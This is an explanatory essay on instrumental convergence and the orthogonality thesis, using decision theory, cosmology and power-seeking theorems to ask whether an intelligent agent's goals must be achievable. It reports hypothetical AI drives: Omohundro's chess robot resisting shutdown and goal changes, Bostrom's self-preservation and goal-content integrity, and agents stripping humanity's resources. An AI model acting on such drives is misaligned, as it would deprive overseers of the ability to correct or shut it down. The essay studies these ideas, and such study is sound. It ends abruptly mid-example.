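# Instrumental Convergence and Whether an Intelligent Agent's Goals Must Be Achievable

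## Final goals, instrumental goals and the two theses

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different ultimate aims to seek many of the same means. An agent is anything that acts to bring about some results rather than others, such as a person, a company or perhaps a computer program. An agent that wants to win at chess and one that wants to cure a disease both have a reason to stay in working order, learn about their surroundings and gather money or energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any aim. Most writers on the two claims have advanced artificial intelligence in mind, since a designed mind need not share the wants that evolution gave to animals. But the claims also bear on the general question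 of whether an agent that reasons very well can have a goal that nothing could fulfil.

### Goals, utilities and policies

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. Many philosophers would say "intrinsic" instead of "final", but the two words can differ in meaning. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, describe a usage on which a thing's intrinsic value depends on its internal properties, while its final value is its value as an end. For example, someone may treasure a letter for its own sake because of who wrote it, which is a fact about the letter's history rather than its internal properties. Only final value matters for the theory of instrumental goals.

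Decision theorists use numbers to represent goals like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who doesn't know whether it will rain. She would most like to end up dry with her hands free, but she would rather be dry and carry an umbrella than get wet. She cares about these three outcomes for their own sake. The umbrella is only a means, and if she takes it, it is because it might rain.

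A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose that the walker's function gives 10 to being dry and free, 5 to being dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to being wet. Suppose also that her credence in rain (the probability she gives to it) is 0.6. The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

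EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

If she takes the umbrella, she ends up dry and encumbered whatever the weather, so the expected utility of taking it is 5. If she leaves it, the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. This result depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences. If her credence in rain is p, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which is more than 5 when p is below one half. If a brighter sky lowered her credence below that point, she would lose the instrumental goal of having an umbrella, but her final preferences would be unchanged.

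The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. If the three outcomes had utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the ranking would be the same, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to the choice, because all the expected utilities change in the same way. Utility is like temperature in this respect, which people can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a utility of zero has no special meaning.

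A utility function can represent a goal. If an agent wants only one particular thing to happen, its utility function can assign 1 to every outcome in which that thing happens and 0 to all others. The expected utility of an act is then the probability that the act leads to success. A goal that can be achieved to different degrees, such as winning as many games of chess as possible, needs a function with more than two values.

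Most agents have to choose more than once. A policy is a complete plan that says what the agent does in each situation it may meet. Suppose that the walker, with her original utilities, can look up a perfectly reliable forecast before she sets out. She then has four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella whatever the forecast | 5 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 4 |
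| Take it if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 |
| Leave it if the forecast is for rain, otherwise take it | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

The best policy that uses the forecast is worth 7 and the best that ignores it is worth 5, so the forecast is worth 2 to the walker. Bostrom gives this difference as the standard measure of the value of information. He points out that in the formal models it is never negative, at least for agents that place no final value on knowledge or ignorance and whose minds others cannot read. The walker therefore has a reason to look up the weather, even though she has no interest in meteorology for its own sake.

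Expected utility is the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, but it has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's second entry on *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) covers its rivals and the four difficulties that prompted them: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption about an agent, and he doubts the arguments that any well-optimised agent must satisfy it. He also points out that the assumption places no limit on the content of final goals, because an agent can maximise expected utility with any ranking of outcomes.

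### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. His thesis is that, in principle, "more or less any" level of intelligence can go together with "more or less any" final goal. A brilliant artificial mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to maximize the number of paperclips in existence, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

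Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and his argument relies on this narrow sense. An agent can search for the best plan for any goal, so skill at the search does not by itself favour one goal over another. Even if real wisdom brings kindness with it, that would not contradict his argument.

Bostrom illustrates the gap with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be an impeccable planner, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

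A more serious worry is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is truly good and that this discovery would change what it wants. David Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone and that action always requires a desire as well. If he was right, the discovery alone would not change the agent's goals. Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he offers other replies. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs produce. Or it might be superb at instrumental reasoning but lack whatever faculty lets a fully rational being grasp moral facts. These replies show that great intelligence combined with strange goals is conceivable on several views of ethics. They don't estimate how often such minds would arise, but the thesis claims only that they are possible in principle. It also doesn't follow that an engineer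 could easily give a machine a goal of her choice.

The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. To have a goal at all, an agent may need to connect it to how it makes decisions, which also takes some computing power. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long. Later writers, including Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have added other restrictions.

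### Drives and convergent goals

The idea that different goals lead to similar behaviour is older than Bostrom's name for it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk the same year, published in transcript as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off, and it will try to get more computing power, because that would make it play better. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that it would resist a programmer who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then spend less time on chess. All of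 this behaviour follows from one harmless-looking goal and some knowledge of the world, without any fear of death or love of power.

In the 2013 essay, Omohundro sorts the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. He never thought they held for every conceivable goal. For example, a system whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he calls such goals "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems.

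Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, he remarks, although filing one serves a great many of the purposes people have. His own version is the instrumental convergence thesis. It is the claim that several instrumental values exist whose attainment would raise the chances that an agent realises its goal, and would do so "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

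- Self-preservation: an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there to act.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals unchanged: an agent is more likely to promote its present goals later on if it still has them then, though Bostrom allows for exceptions.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information tend to lead to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
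- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same materials and energy into more of what the agent wants.
- Resource acquisition: with mature technology an agent could put matter, energy, space and time to use for almost any project.

An agent with a modest final goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that maximises expected utility and wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be quite certain that it counted correctly or that each clip meets the specification, so it runs a test. Each further test makes success slightly more probable. The gains shrink quickly, but if nothing else the agent could do has a higher expected utility, it will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests. The example depends on the agent being able to get these resources without giving up anything it cares about. Bostrom expects much less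 acquisition where the agent would have to give up a lot, or where rivals have already taken the resources.

The other convergent goals can also take more resources than they are worth to a particular agent in a particular situation. An agent that can consult a reliable expert, for example, may have little use for more knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, because a stationary animal has little need for complex information processing.

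The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom joins with the word "implying" in the instrumental convergence thesis. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain values would increase the chances of an agent's final goal being realized, across many goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. The second does not follow from the first, because agents commonly have several goals at once, and a means to one may damage another. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. His objection is strongest against predictions about agents with many values, and much weaker against Bostrom's single-minded calculator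 of pi, which has no second goal that could conflict with the first.

### Strange goals, familiar behaviour

Bostrom uses the convergence thesis to argue that a highly intelligent agent's behaviour is partly predictable, even though the orthogonality thesis allows it almost any final goal. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's final goal can still expect it to protect itself and gather resources, because doing so would help it achieve most of the goals it might have. Bostrom thinks such predictions become more useful as intelligence increases, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would actually help it.

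An observer can predict an agent's instrumental goals without predicting its plans, because a very capable agent may find ways to gather resources that no human would think of. Tarsney defends the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he also proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give without substantive knowledge of its final goals. He argues that ranking options by power is more informative when the agent has a good prospect of absolute or nearly absolute power.

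Both theses leave open whether a very intelligent agent's goals must be achievable. Bostrom describes convergent values as ones that raise the chances of "the agent's goal being realized", which seems to imply that the agent has some chance of success. But people have spent years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians have proved impossible, and the orthogonality thesis's phrase "more or less any final goal" seems to allow a very intelligent agent to have the same goal.

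## What it means for a goal to be realisable

Someone who tries to square the circle has a goal that she will never achieve. The word "implementable" is ambiguous between having a goal and achieving it. A designer implements a goal by building it into an agent, while an agent implements a goal by bringing about what the goal describes. Some goals may be implementable by a designer but not by the agent that has them.

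### Having a goal and achieving it

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an agent can have. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, restates it as the claim that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He considers that "can exist" could mean either that such an agent is possible in theory or that people could build one if they could build artificial intelligence at all. Neither reading requires the agent to achieve its goal. Armstrong even allows logically impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

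*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. Under the strong version, the thesis holds in every environment, while the weak version requires only that a combination of intelligence and goal be possible in some environment. Both versions concern only whether an agent can have that intelligence and that goal together, not whether it can achieve the goal, which also partly depends on its environment.

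The instrumental convergence thesis, by contrast, is about achievement. Bostrom's convergent values raise the chances of a goal "being realized". Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes power as convergent if a wide variety of agents would find that it helps them achieve their goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work about AI, defines a type of strategy as convergent if the best policies for most briefly describable goals are likely to be of that type. A policy is best for a goal because of its results, so this is also a claim about achievement.

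The two senses are easy to confuse. Armstrong lists what someone must accept if they deny his thesis for some goal G. They must hold that no efficient real-world algorithm could have G as its goal, and that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G. He thinks the second claim runs counter to everything we know about human nature. But if G is the disproof of modus ponens, the society would fail only because G is impossible, and people could still want G and work hard at it.

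Some other concepts do require a goal that the agent can achieve. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for example, is about what it takes for a person or organisation to be in control of something. It allows the controller's goals to be vague, or even unstated, but requires them to be "plausibly achievable". On this account, an agent could have an impossible goal without being in control of whether it comes about.

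### Why an agent may fail

Philosophers often define a narrower kind of possibility by holding more facts fixed, a method Kment (2017) sets out formally in *Notes to Varieties of Modality*. An event is logically possible if a consistent description of the world could include it. It is physically possible if that description can also include the laws of physics. Adding the agent's present situation narrows the possibilities further.

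A goal is realisable if some course of events allowed by logic and physics would fulfil it. A realisable goal is reachable if the agent pursuing it could bring it about from its present situation. Separately, a goal is tractable if a feasible amount of computation would find good policies for it.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supplies the examples of contradiction and intractability in this table:

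| Obstacle | Why the agent fails | Example | What might remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No consistent description of the world fulfils the goal | Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd | Nothing |
| Conflict with physics | Every course of events that fulfils the goal breaks a law of physics | Changing the past | Nothing, unless the supposed law is false |
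| Out of reach | Physics allows the result, but this agent cannot bring it about from here | Making paperclips from matter beyond the cosmic horizon | An earlier start or a different starting place |
| Intractability | No feasible computation finds a good policy | Making a hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero | A better method or much more computing power |
| Reference to nothing | The goal's terms do not pick out anything real | Sending souls to heaven, if there are no souls | A new interpretation of the goal |
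| Reference to the agent itself | Pursuing or achieving the goal may change the agent that has it | Becoming less intelligent | It depends on the goal |

The souls example comes from Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Many goals about the agent itself, such as learning French, present no special difficulty.

Some contradictions are harder to see than the one about the apples. Someone could understand every word of "square the circle with ruler and compass" without noticing that the task is impossible.

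Changing the past is a disputed example of a conflict with physics, because it may be a logical contradiction instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013) reports arguments that time travel is physically possible and arguments that it is logically impossible. Swartz (1993) finds no contradiction in merely travelling to the past, but does find one in making the past different from what it was, since the same event would then both have happened and not have happened. The philosopher Peter Vranas, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Time Travel*, distinguishes "transforming" the past from "replacing" it and argues that only transforming it is impossible. A machine that does useful work forever without a supply of energy is a less disputed example, because its description seems consistent but the laws of thermodynamics rule it out.

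A goal can be realisable and still be out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far any influence that leaves the Earth today could ever travel. Nothing moves faster than light, and the space between distant galaxies is expanding. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t compared with its scale today. The furthest galaxy that a light signal sent now could ever reach is at present at a distance of

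D = c ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light. This distance is finite if a(t) grows fast enough. In the standard cosmological model, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. Suppose for simplicity that they did so from today, and measure the signal's progress on a map of present distances. It would cover 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on. Each stage is half as long as the one before, so the total never passes 17.3 billion light years. Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion, because space is now expanding at a slightly faster rate than it will in the long run.

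Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. The observable universe extends much further, to 46.4 billion light years, because we see distant galaxies by light that left them long ago. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are close enough for us ever to affect, and the share is shrinking. An agent that wants to turn a particular galaxy into paperclips may therefore be able to achieve its goal if it starts today, but not after a long delay. Even then, someone who lives near the galaxy might make the paperclips, which would fulfil the agent's goal without any contribution from the agent.

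The hash goal fails for a different reason. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, and with a good one the smallest change in the data gives an unrelated number. Arbital's example uses SHA512, which has 2^512 possible results, or about 10^154. If these behave like random numbers, any given state of the universe has one chance in 10^154 of producing zero. Physics presumably allows a vast number of states that would, and the universe might pass through one by luck. But an agent trying to bring one about would have to know the state of the universe in impossible detail and predict exactly how each of its acts would change it. It would then have to find the rare act that gave the right hash, and nobody knows a method much better than trying one possibility after another. Arbital points out that we couldn't work out how to do this even if aliens offered to pay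 us, but would have no special difficulty working out how to make paperclips for them.

The hash goal takes only a sentence to state but a heavy computation to achieve. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) mentions measuring a goal's complexity either by the length of its shortest possible description or by the time and memory an agent needs to achieve it. Conversely, a billion random digits have no short description, but a computer can easily copy them out. A very long description mainly makes a goal hard to have, whereas a heavy computation makes it hard to achieve, even if the agent can easily remember it. Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, since an agent with such a goal could hardly function.

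### Finishing a goal and making progress on it

An agent can never finish calculating the decimals of pi, because there is no last one, but it can always calculate more. The goal "calculate the decimals of pi" could therefore stand for at least two utility functions. One assigns 1 to an outcome in which the agent has calculated every decimal and 0 to all others. This goal is impossible to achieve to any degree, because every reachable outcome has a utility of 0. Another assigns each outcome a utility equal to the number of decimals the agent has calculated, and an ordinary computer can make progress on that goal.

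The agent probably could not make progress forever. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that the standard model predicts a universe that expands without end and settles into a state of maximum entropy, in which nothing can extract more work. In such a universe, a computer that needs usable energy would stop at some finite number of decimals, even though there are always more to calculate.

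Other goals have no finishing point because the agent has to keep something as it is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of keeping an office within 2°C of 20°C, a goal that is fulfilled whenever the temperature is in that range. A goal about the state of the world should therefore specify when the world must be in that state. Tegmark argues that a truly well-defined goal would specify the arrangement of every particle at the end of time. He doubts that there is a well-defined end of time, and an arrangement that the agent completed earlier would typically not last.

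Many of the goals in the literature have the form "as much as possible", such as making as many paperclips as possible. No number of paperclips counts as finishing, so it is better to ask two other questions about these goals:

- Does utility differ between the outcomes that the agent can reach?
- Does the agent have a best option, meaning one that is at least as good as every other?

In our universe, a paperclip maximiser would probably make more paperclips under some policies than others. There is probably also a largest number it could make, which would follow if it can only ever use a finite amount of matter and energy. Another agent might want as many tables as possible to hold a number of apples that is both even and odd. No number is both, so the agent scores zero whatever it does. All its options tie for best, and its goal gives it no reason to choose one over another.

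An agent can also have better and worse options without having a best one. Suppose an agent has unlimited time and resources and wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible. Each day it can either double the speed of its computer or stop improving it and spend one final day calculating. If the computer starts at a thousand decimals a day, stopping after n days of improvements yields 1,000 × 2^n decimals. Another day of improvements always doubles the result, but an agent that improves its computer forever never calculates anything, so no policy is best.

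Putting an upper limit on utility does not always restore a best option. Suppose stopping after n days has a utility of 1 − 1/2^n, and never stopping has a utility of 0. Stopping a day later is still always better. But stopping after ten days gives a utility within a thousandth of the upper limit of 1, so it is nearly as good as any other option. When utility has no upper limit, no option is nearly as good as all the others.

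### What is possible and what the agent believes possible

Whether a goal is reachable depends on the world and the agent's place in it, but the agent has to choose what to do based on its beliefs about whether the goal is reachable. Philosophers call something "epistemically possible" if it may be true given what someone knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example that it might rain tomorrow, given what we know about the weather. Before mathematicians proved that nobody could square the circle, success was epistemically possible for the people who attempted it, though it was never logically possible. An agent can also mistakenly dismiss a goal that it could have reached.

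The agent's estimate of its chance of success is its credence that the goal is reachable multiplied by its probability of success if it is. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 that a certain proof exists, and thinks a year's work would have a 0.5 probability of finding it if it does. Its estimate is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If there is no such proof, the true chance is zero, but the agent doesn't know that.

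The cosmic horizon shows how hard it can be to find out what is reachable. Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating as the standard model predicts, and he warns that new evidence could overturn this assumption. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to measure how the expansion has changed over time. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) allows the strength of dark energy, which drives the acceleration, to vary over time. When it combines the DESI data with measurements of the oldest light in the universe, it finds a departure from the standard model of about three standard deviations. In *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, Turyshev (2026) calls the mismatch mild. Varying dark energy would not necessarily remove the horizon, which depends on how space expands over the whole future. An agent that wants to influence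 a galaxy 20 billion light years away should therefore consider it very probably, though not certainly, out of reach.

Even in much simpler surroundings, an agent can struggle to tell which goals are impossible. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes agents built on language models that choose their own goals, such as grasping a rabbit or growing a coyote, in a small text-based world. About 80% of the goals are impossible in the situation where the agent encounters them. Sometimes the object is missing, as when the agent is supposed to grasp a bed in a room without one. Sometimes the reason is less direct. The agent can't grow a carnivore in a room without plants, for example, because it needs a herbivore to grow the carnivore and plants to grow the herbivore. To avoid wasting effort, the agent has to work out why one goal is impossible and apply what it learned to goals it hasn't tried.

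An agent can be uncertain about success as well as about possibility, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

### What more intelligence adds

A more intelligent agent can find better policies, but it is subject to the same laws of physics as any other agent. Chess has a similar limit. A player with a king and a rook can force checkmate against a lone king, and a stronger player will find the moves that a beginner may miss. But no player, however strong, can give checkmate with only a king, because no legal position allows it.

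*General agents contain world models* (2025) makes the same comparison in general terms. It defines an optimal agent as one whose policy gives the highest possible probability of achieving each goal in a given set, and it measures other agents by how far they fall short of that maximum. Becoming more capable brings an agent closer to the maximum but doesn't raise it. For an impossible goal the maximum is zero, so an agent that does nothing performs as well as the optimal one.

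A policy can include years of research and the building of a rocket, so advances in technology are not a counterexample. People in the twentieth century could travel to the Moon when people in the Middle Ages could not, largely because of what had been learned in between, but the laws of physics allowed the journey all along. Speed of thought can also matter because the policy includes the research. If one agent takes a million years to design a spacecraft and another takes a week, the faster agent may reach galaxies that will have crossed the horizon before the slower one is ready to leave.

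Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might exploit undiscovered physical phenomena. It could then achieve things that the laws of physics allow but present-day physicists believe impossible. Greater intelligence can also reveal that a goal is harder than it looked, or impossible. For example, a better mathematician still can't square the circle, but she is more likely to find the proof that it can't be done.

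## Whether instrumental convergence implies that goals are realisable

The thought that a very intelligent agent must have an achievable goal rests on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Convergent means, such as resources and survival, raise the chance that an agent achieves its goal.
2. Nothing can raise the chance of a goal that has no chance whatever the agent does.
3. Therefore, every sufficiently intelligent agent has a realisable goal.

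The premise about chances is true. A chance can't be below zero, so if something has raised it, it must now be above zero. But the premise about convergent means is true of many goals, not all, so it can't support a conclusion about every agent.

### A wide range is not all

Bostrom limits his thesis to a wide range of goals and situations. He introduces it more boldly, describing the convergent objectives as useful for "almost any final goal", but "almost" still allows exceptions. Arbital describes a claim of convergence as being about "a default or a majority of cases". For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips without using any superconductors has no use for superconducting cables, even if they help with most other projects.

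Someone could repair the argument by concluding only that goals within the thesis's wide range must be realisable. This weaker conclusion is true, but it can't help anyone find out whether a particular goal is realisable. To decide whether a goal belongs in the range, we first have to know whether resources and survival would raise its chance of success, and so whether it has any chance at all. Squaring the circle, for example, would remain impossible however much money, time or expert help a person had, so that goal is outside the range. We know this from the proof that the task is impossible, not from the convergence thesis. The example doesn't refute the thesis either, because the thesis applies to a wide range of goals, not to all of them.

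### Pursuit depends on belief

The second part of Bostrom's thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the convergent means. What an agent pursues depends on what it believes, and it can be wrong about what is possible. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers that could search for a proof. If the hypothesis is false, no proof exists and the search can't succeed. But the machine doesn't know that when it starts building, and even a small credence that a proof exists might make the search seem worthwhile.

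Someone who watched the machine build its computers could infer that it thought a proof might exist, but not that one did. An agent that wrongly concludes that its goal is impossible may ignore resources that would have let it succeed. Greater intelligence should make an agent less likely to misjudge whether a goal is achievable, but there may be facts about what is possible that no agent could get evidence for.

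A means can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Thorstad's example was a man with several values who won't rob a bank. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow shows that this can be true even for an agent with a single goal, because getting the means takes time or other resources. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by stopping to develop advanced technology, because that would delay the delivery. Gallow also says that becoming a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

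### What survives of the argument

Part of the argument is sound, but it needs careful wording. Suppose that an agent wants to visit a galaxy beyond the cosmic horizon. A ship that travelled faster than light would raise its chance of success, but the laws of physics rule out the ship as well as the journey. The statement "having this would raise the agent's chances" can be true of a means that the agent could never have. The sound part of the argument therefore applies only to means that the agent can get:

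If an agent can make its goal more probable by securing some means, then at least one of its available policies gives the goal a chance above zero.

An agent can raise its chance of achieving a goal only if the goal is reachable, at least with luck. If no available policy gives the goal any chance of success, the agent's only reasons to seek resources are mistaken beliefs or other goals.

When an agent can achieve a goal to different degrees, a means can raise its expected utility only if at least two outcomes that the agent could reach differ in utility. This doesn't imply that the agent could reach the best outcome, or even that there is one, as the example of the decimals of pi shows.

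### Arbital's filter

The same assumption about reachable outcomes is present in the more exact versions of the thesis. Arbital makes its definition, which refers to most briefly describable goals, more exact in what it calls a semiformalization. One can read it as a procedure:

1. Choose a simple programming language, such as the language of Turing machines or a version of Python without most of its libraries, and a simple way of writing programs as strings of bits (zeros and ones).
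2. Take every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long and treat it as a utility function whose input is a description of an outcome.
3. Remove the programs that can't calculate a utility in a realistic amount of time.
4. Remove the programs for which a realistic amount of computing power couldn't find policies with high expected utility.
5. Choose a type of strategy, such as acquiring resources, and consider the best policy that anyone could find for each remaining utility function.
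6. If at least 90% of the utility functions lead to policies of that type, call the strategy instrumentally convergent.

Nobody could carry out this procedure in full. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, but there are about 2 × 10^301 strings in the permitted range. Arbital leaves the last step to judgement about whether at least 90% of the functions would pass, given what we believe about our universe, and calls the 90% figure arbitrary. About half of all the strings are exactly 1,000 bits long, and 99.9% are longer than 990, so if each string counts equally, a claim about "most" of these goals is mainly about the longest ones.

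The fourth step removes intractable goals. One example is a version of the hash goal whose hash function is simple enough to fit into 1,000 bits. A computer that has a description of an outcome can quickly work out its hash, so the goal passes the test of computing time. But no feasible search would find a policy that produces an outcome with the right hash, so the fourth step removes the goal. The procedure considers convergence only after this step. Every goal on the final list is therefore tractable because the procedure has already removed the intractable ones, and we can't infer that most goals are tractable from the fact that most of them favour acquiring resources.

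The case of contradictory goals is less clear. A program that counts the tables holding both an even and an odd number of apples returns zero for every outcome, which is easy to compute. Whether it passes the fourth step depends on what counts as "high" expected utility. If a policy only has to do as well as any other available policy, every policy qualifies and the search is trivial, but if it has to do better than nothing, no policy qualifies. Even if the program stays on the list, it doesn't favour acquiring resources, because policies that acquire them and policies that don't are tied for best. But a strategy can count as convergent with up to 10% exceptions, so a few such programs wouldn't change the result.

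Arbital also states that an agent would use every joule of energy it could get if, for every plan, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. A paperclip maximiser could use the extra energy to make more paperclips. An agent that wants a button to stay pressed could use the energy of another star to protect it, raising the probability that it stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999. The goal about the apples does not meet this condition, because every plan has an expected utility of zero however much energy it uses.

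Arbital's definition requires a convergent strategy to be better than the best alternative, not just better than doing nothing. For example, a traveller could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a ticket, which works better than staying at home, but she could also get there for $400. If all of an agent's options are equally good, none of them can meet this requirement.

### Resources and feasible strategies

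Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a mathematical model to test the thesis. They divide a universe into regions, each in one of finitely many states. At each step, the agent divides its resources between the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it chooses the feasible strategy with the highest utility. A strategy is feasible if it obeys the universe's rules and never uses resources that the agent doesn't have.

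Their main theorem is about a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Let u be the highest utility the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking resources from this region. Suppose that some plan for the region eventually produces at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels do with energy, and that the resources from this plan would make possible a strategy elsewhere with a utility greater than u. Then every optimal strategy includes at least one action that produces resources in the region.

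A further theorem covers regions that the agent cares about a little. If u is 10 and a region's resources would make a utility of 14 possible, the agent gains 4 by taking them. It will still take them if the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth only 3 to it. If the difference is worth 5, the theorem doesn't settle what the agent will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent with no preferences about the part of the universe where people live would by default strip that part of its resources, and would trade with people only if this were more profitable than taking what it wanted.

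The theorem applies only if the extra resources make a better outcome possible. A toy universe of bits illustrates the model. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or vice versa. If its goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside one region, it will usually burn all or all but one of the bits in that region to get energy for changes elsewhere.

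The agent could instead have the goal of turning a certain bit from X to 1. Its utility is 1 if the bit ends as 1 and 0 otherwise. No action can change an X, so every feasible strategy has a utility of 0. The agent does equally well whether it burns the whole universe or leaves everything alone. Extra energy doesn't let it do any better, so the main theorem no longer applies.

A weaker theorem in the same paper still applies. It requires only that the agent be indifferent to a region and that some plan there produce at least as many resources as it uses, without interfering with an optimal strategy. Under these conditions, at least one optimal strategy produces resources in the region. This is true of the agent with the impossible goal, but only because all its strategies are optimal, including doing nothing.

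This model handles intractable goals differently from Arbital's procedure. Its agent finds the best feasible strategy however much computation that would take, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit makes it more or less omniscient. They think their results still indicate what a less perfect agent would do if it could work out how. Given something like the hash goal, the model's agent would gather whatever resources the best strategy needed, but a real agent would have no way to find that strategy.

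### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), use a network of states instead of regions. Thorstad gives a simplified account of their model. An agent moves from state to state and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. Rewards count for less the further in the future they are, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step. Let V*(s) be the total discounted reward of the best policy that starts in state s, and R(s) the reward for s itself. The agent's power in s is

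Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. The subtraction removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Power in this sense is the average ability to earn rewards in the future.

The theorems compare states by the futures they allow. Suppose one state allows every pattern of future visits that another allows, perhaps after relabelling the states. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the first state as favour the second. A companion theorem shows that, under further conditions, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. An agent that is switched off can only stay off, so most rearrangements of the rewards favour staying on.

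A small example shows how the counting works. An agent can switch itself off, or it can enter a room and settle permanently in either of two places. There is also a fourth state that it can never reach. Suppose that one of the four states has a reward of 1 and the others have none, and that only the agent's final state matters. The reward could be in four positions:

| Where the reward is | What the agent should do |
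|---|---|
| The first place in the room | Enter the room |
| The second place in the room | Enter the room |
| The off state | Switch itself off |
| The unreachable state | Nothing it does makes a difference |

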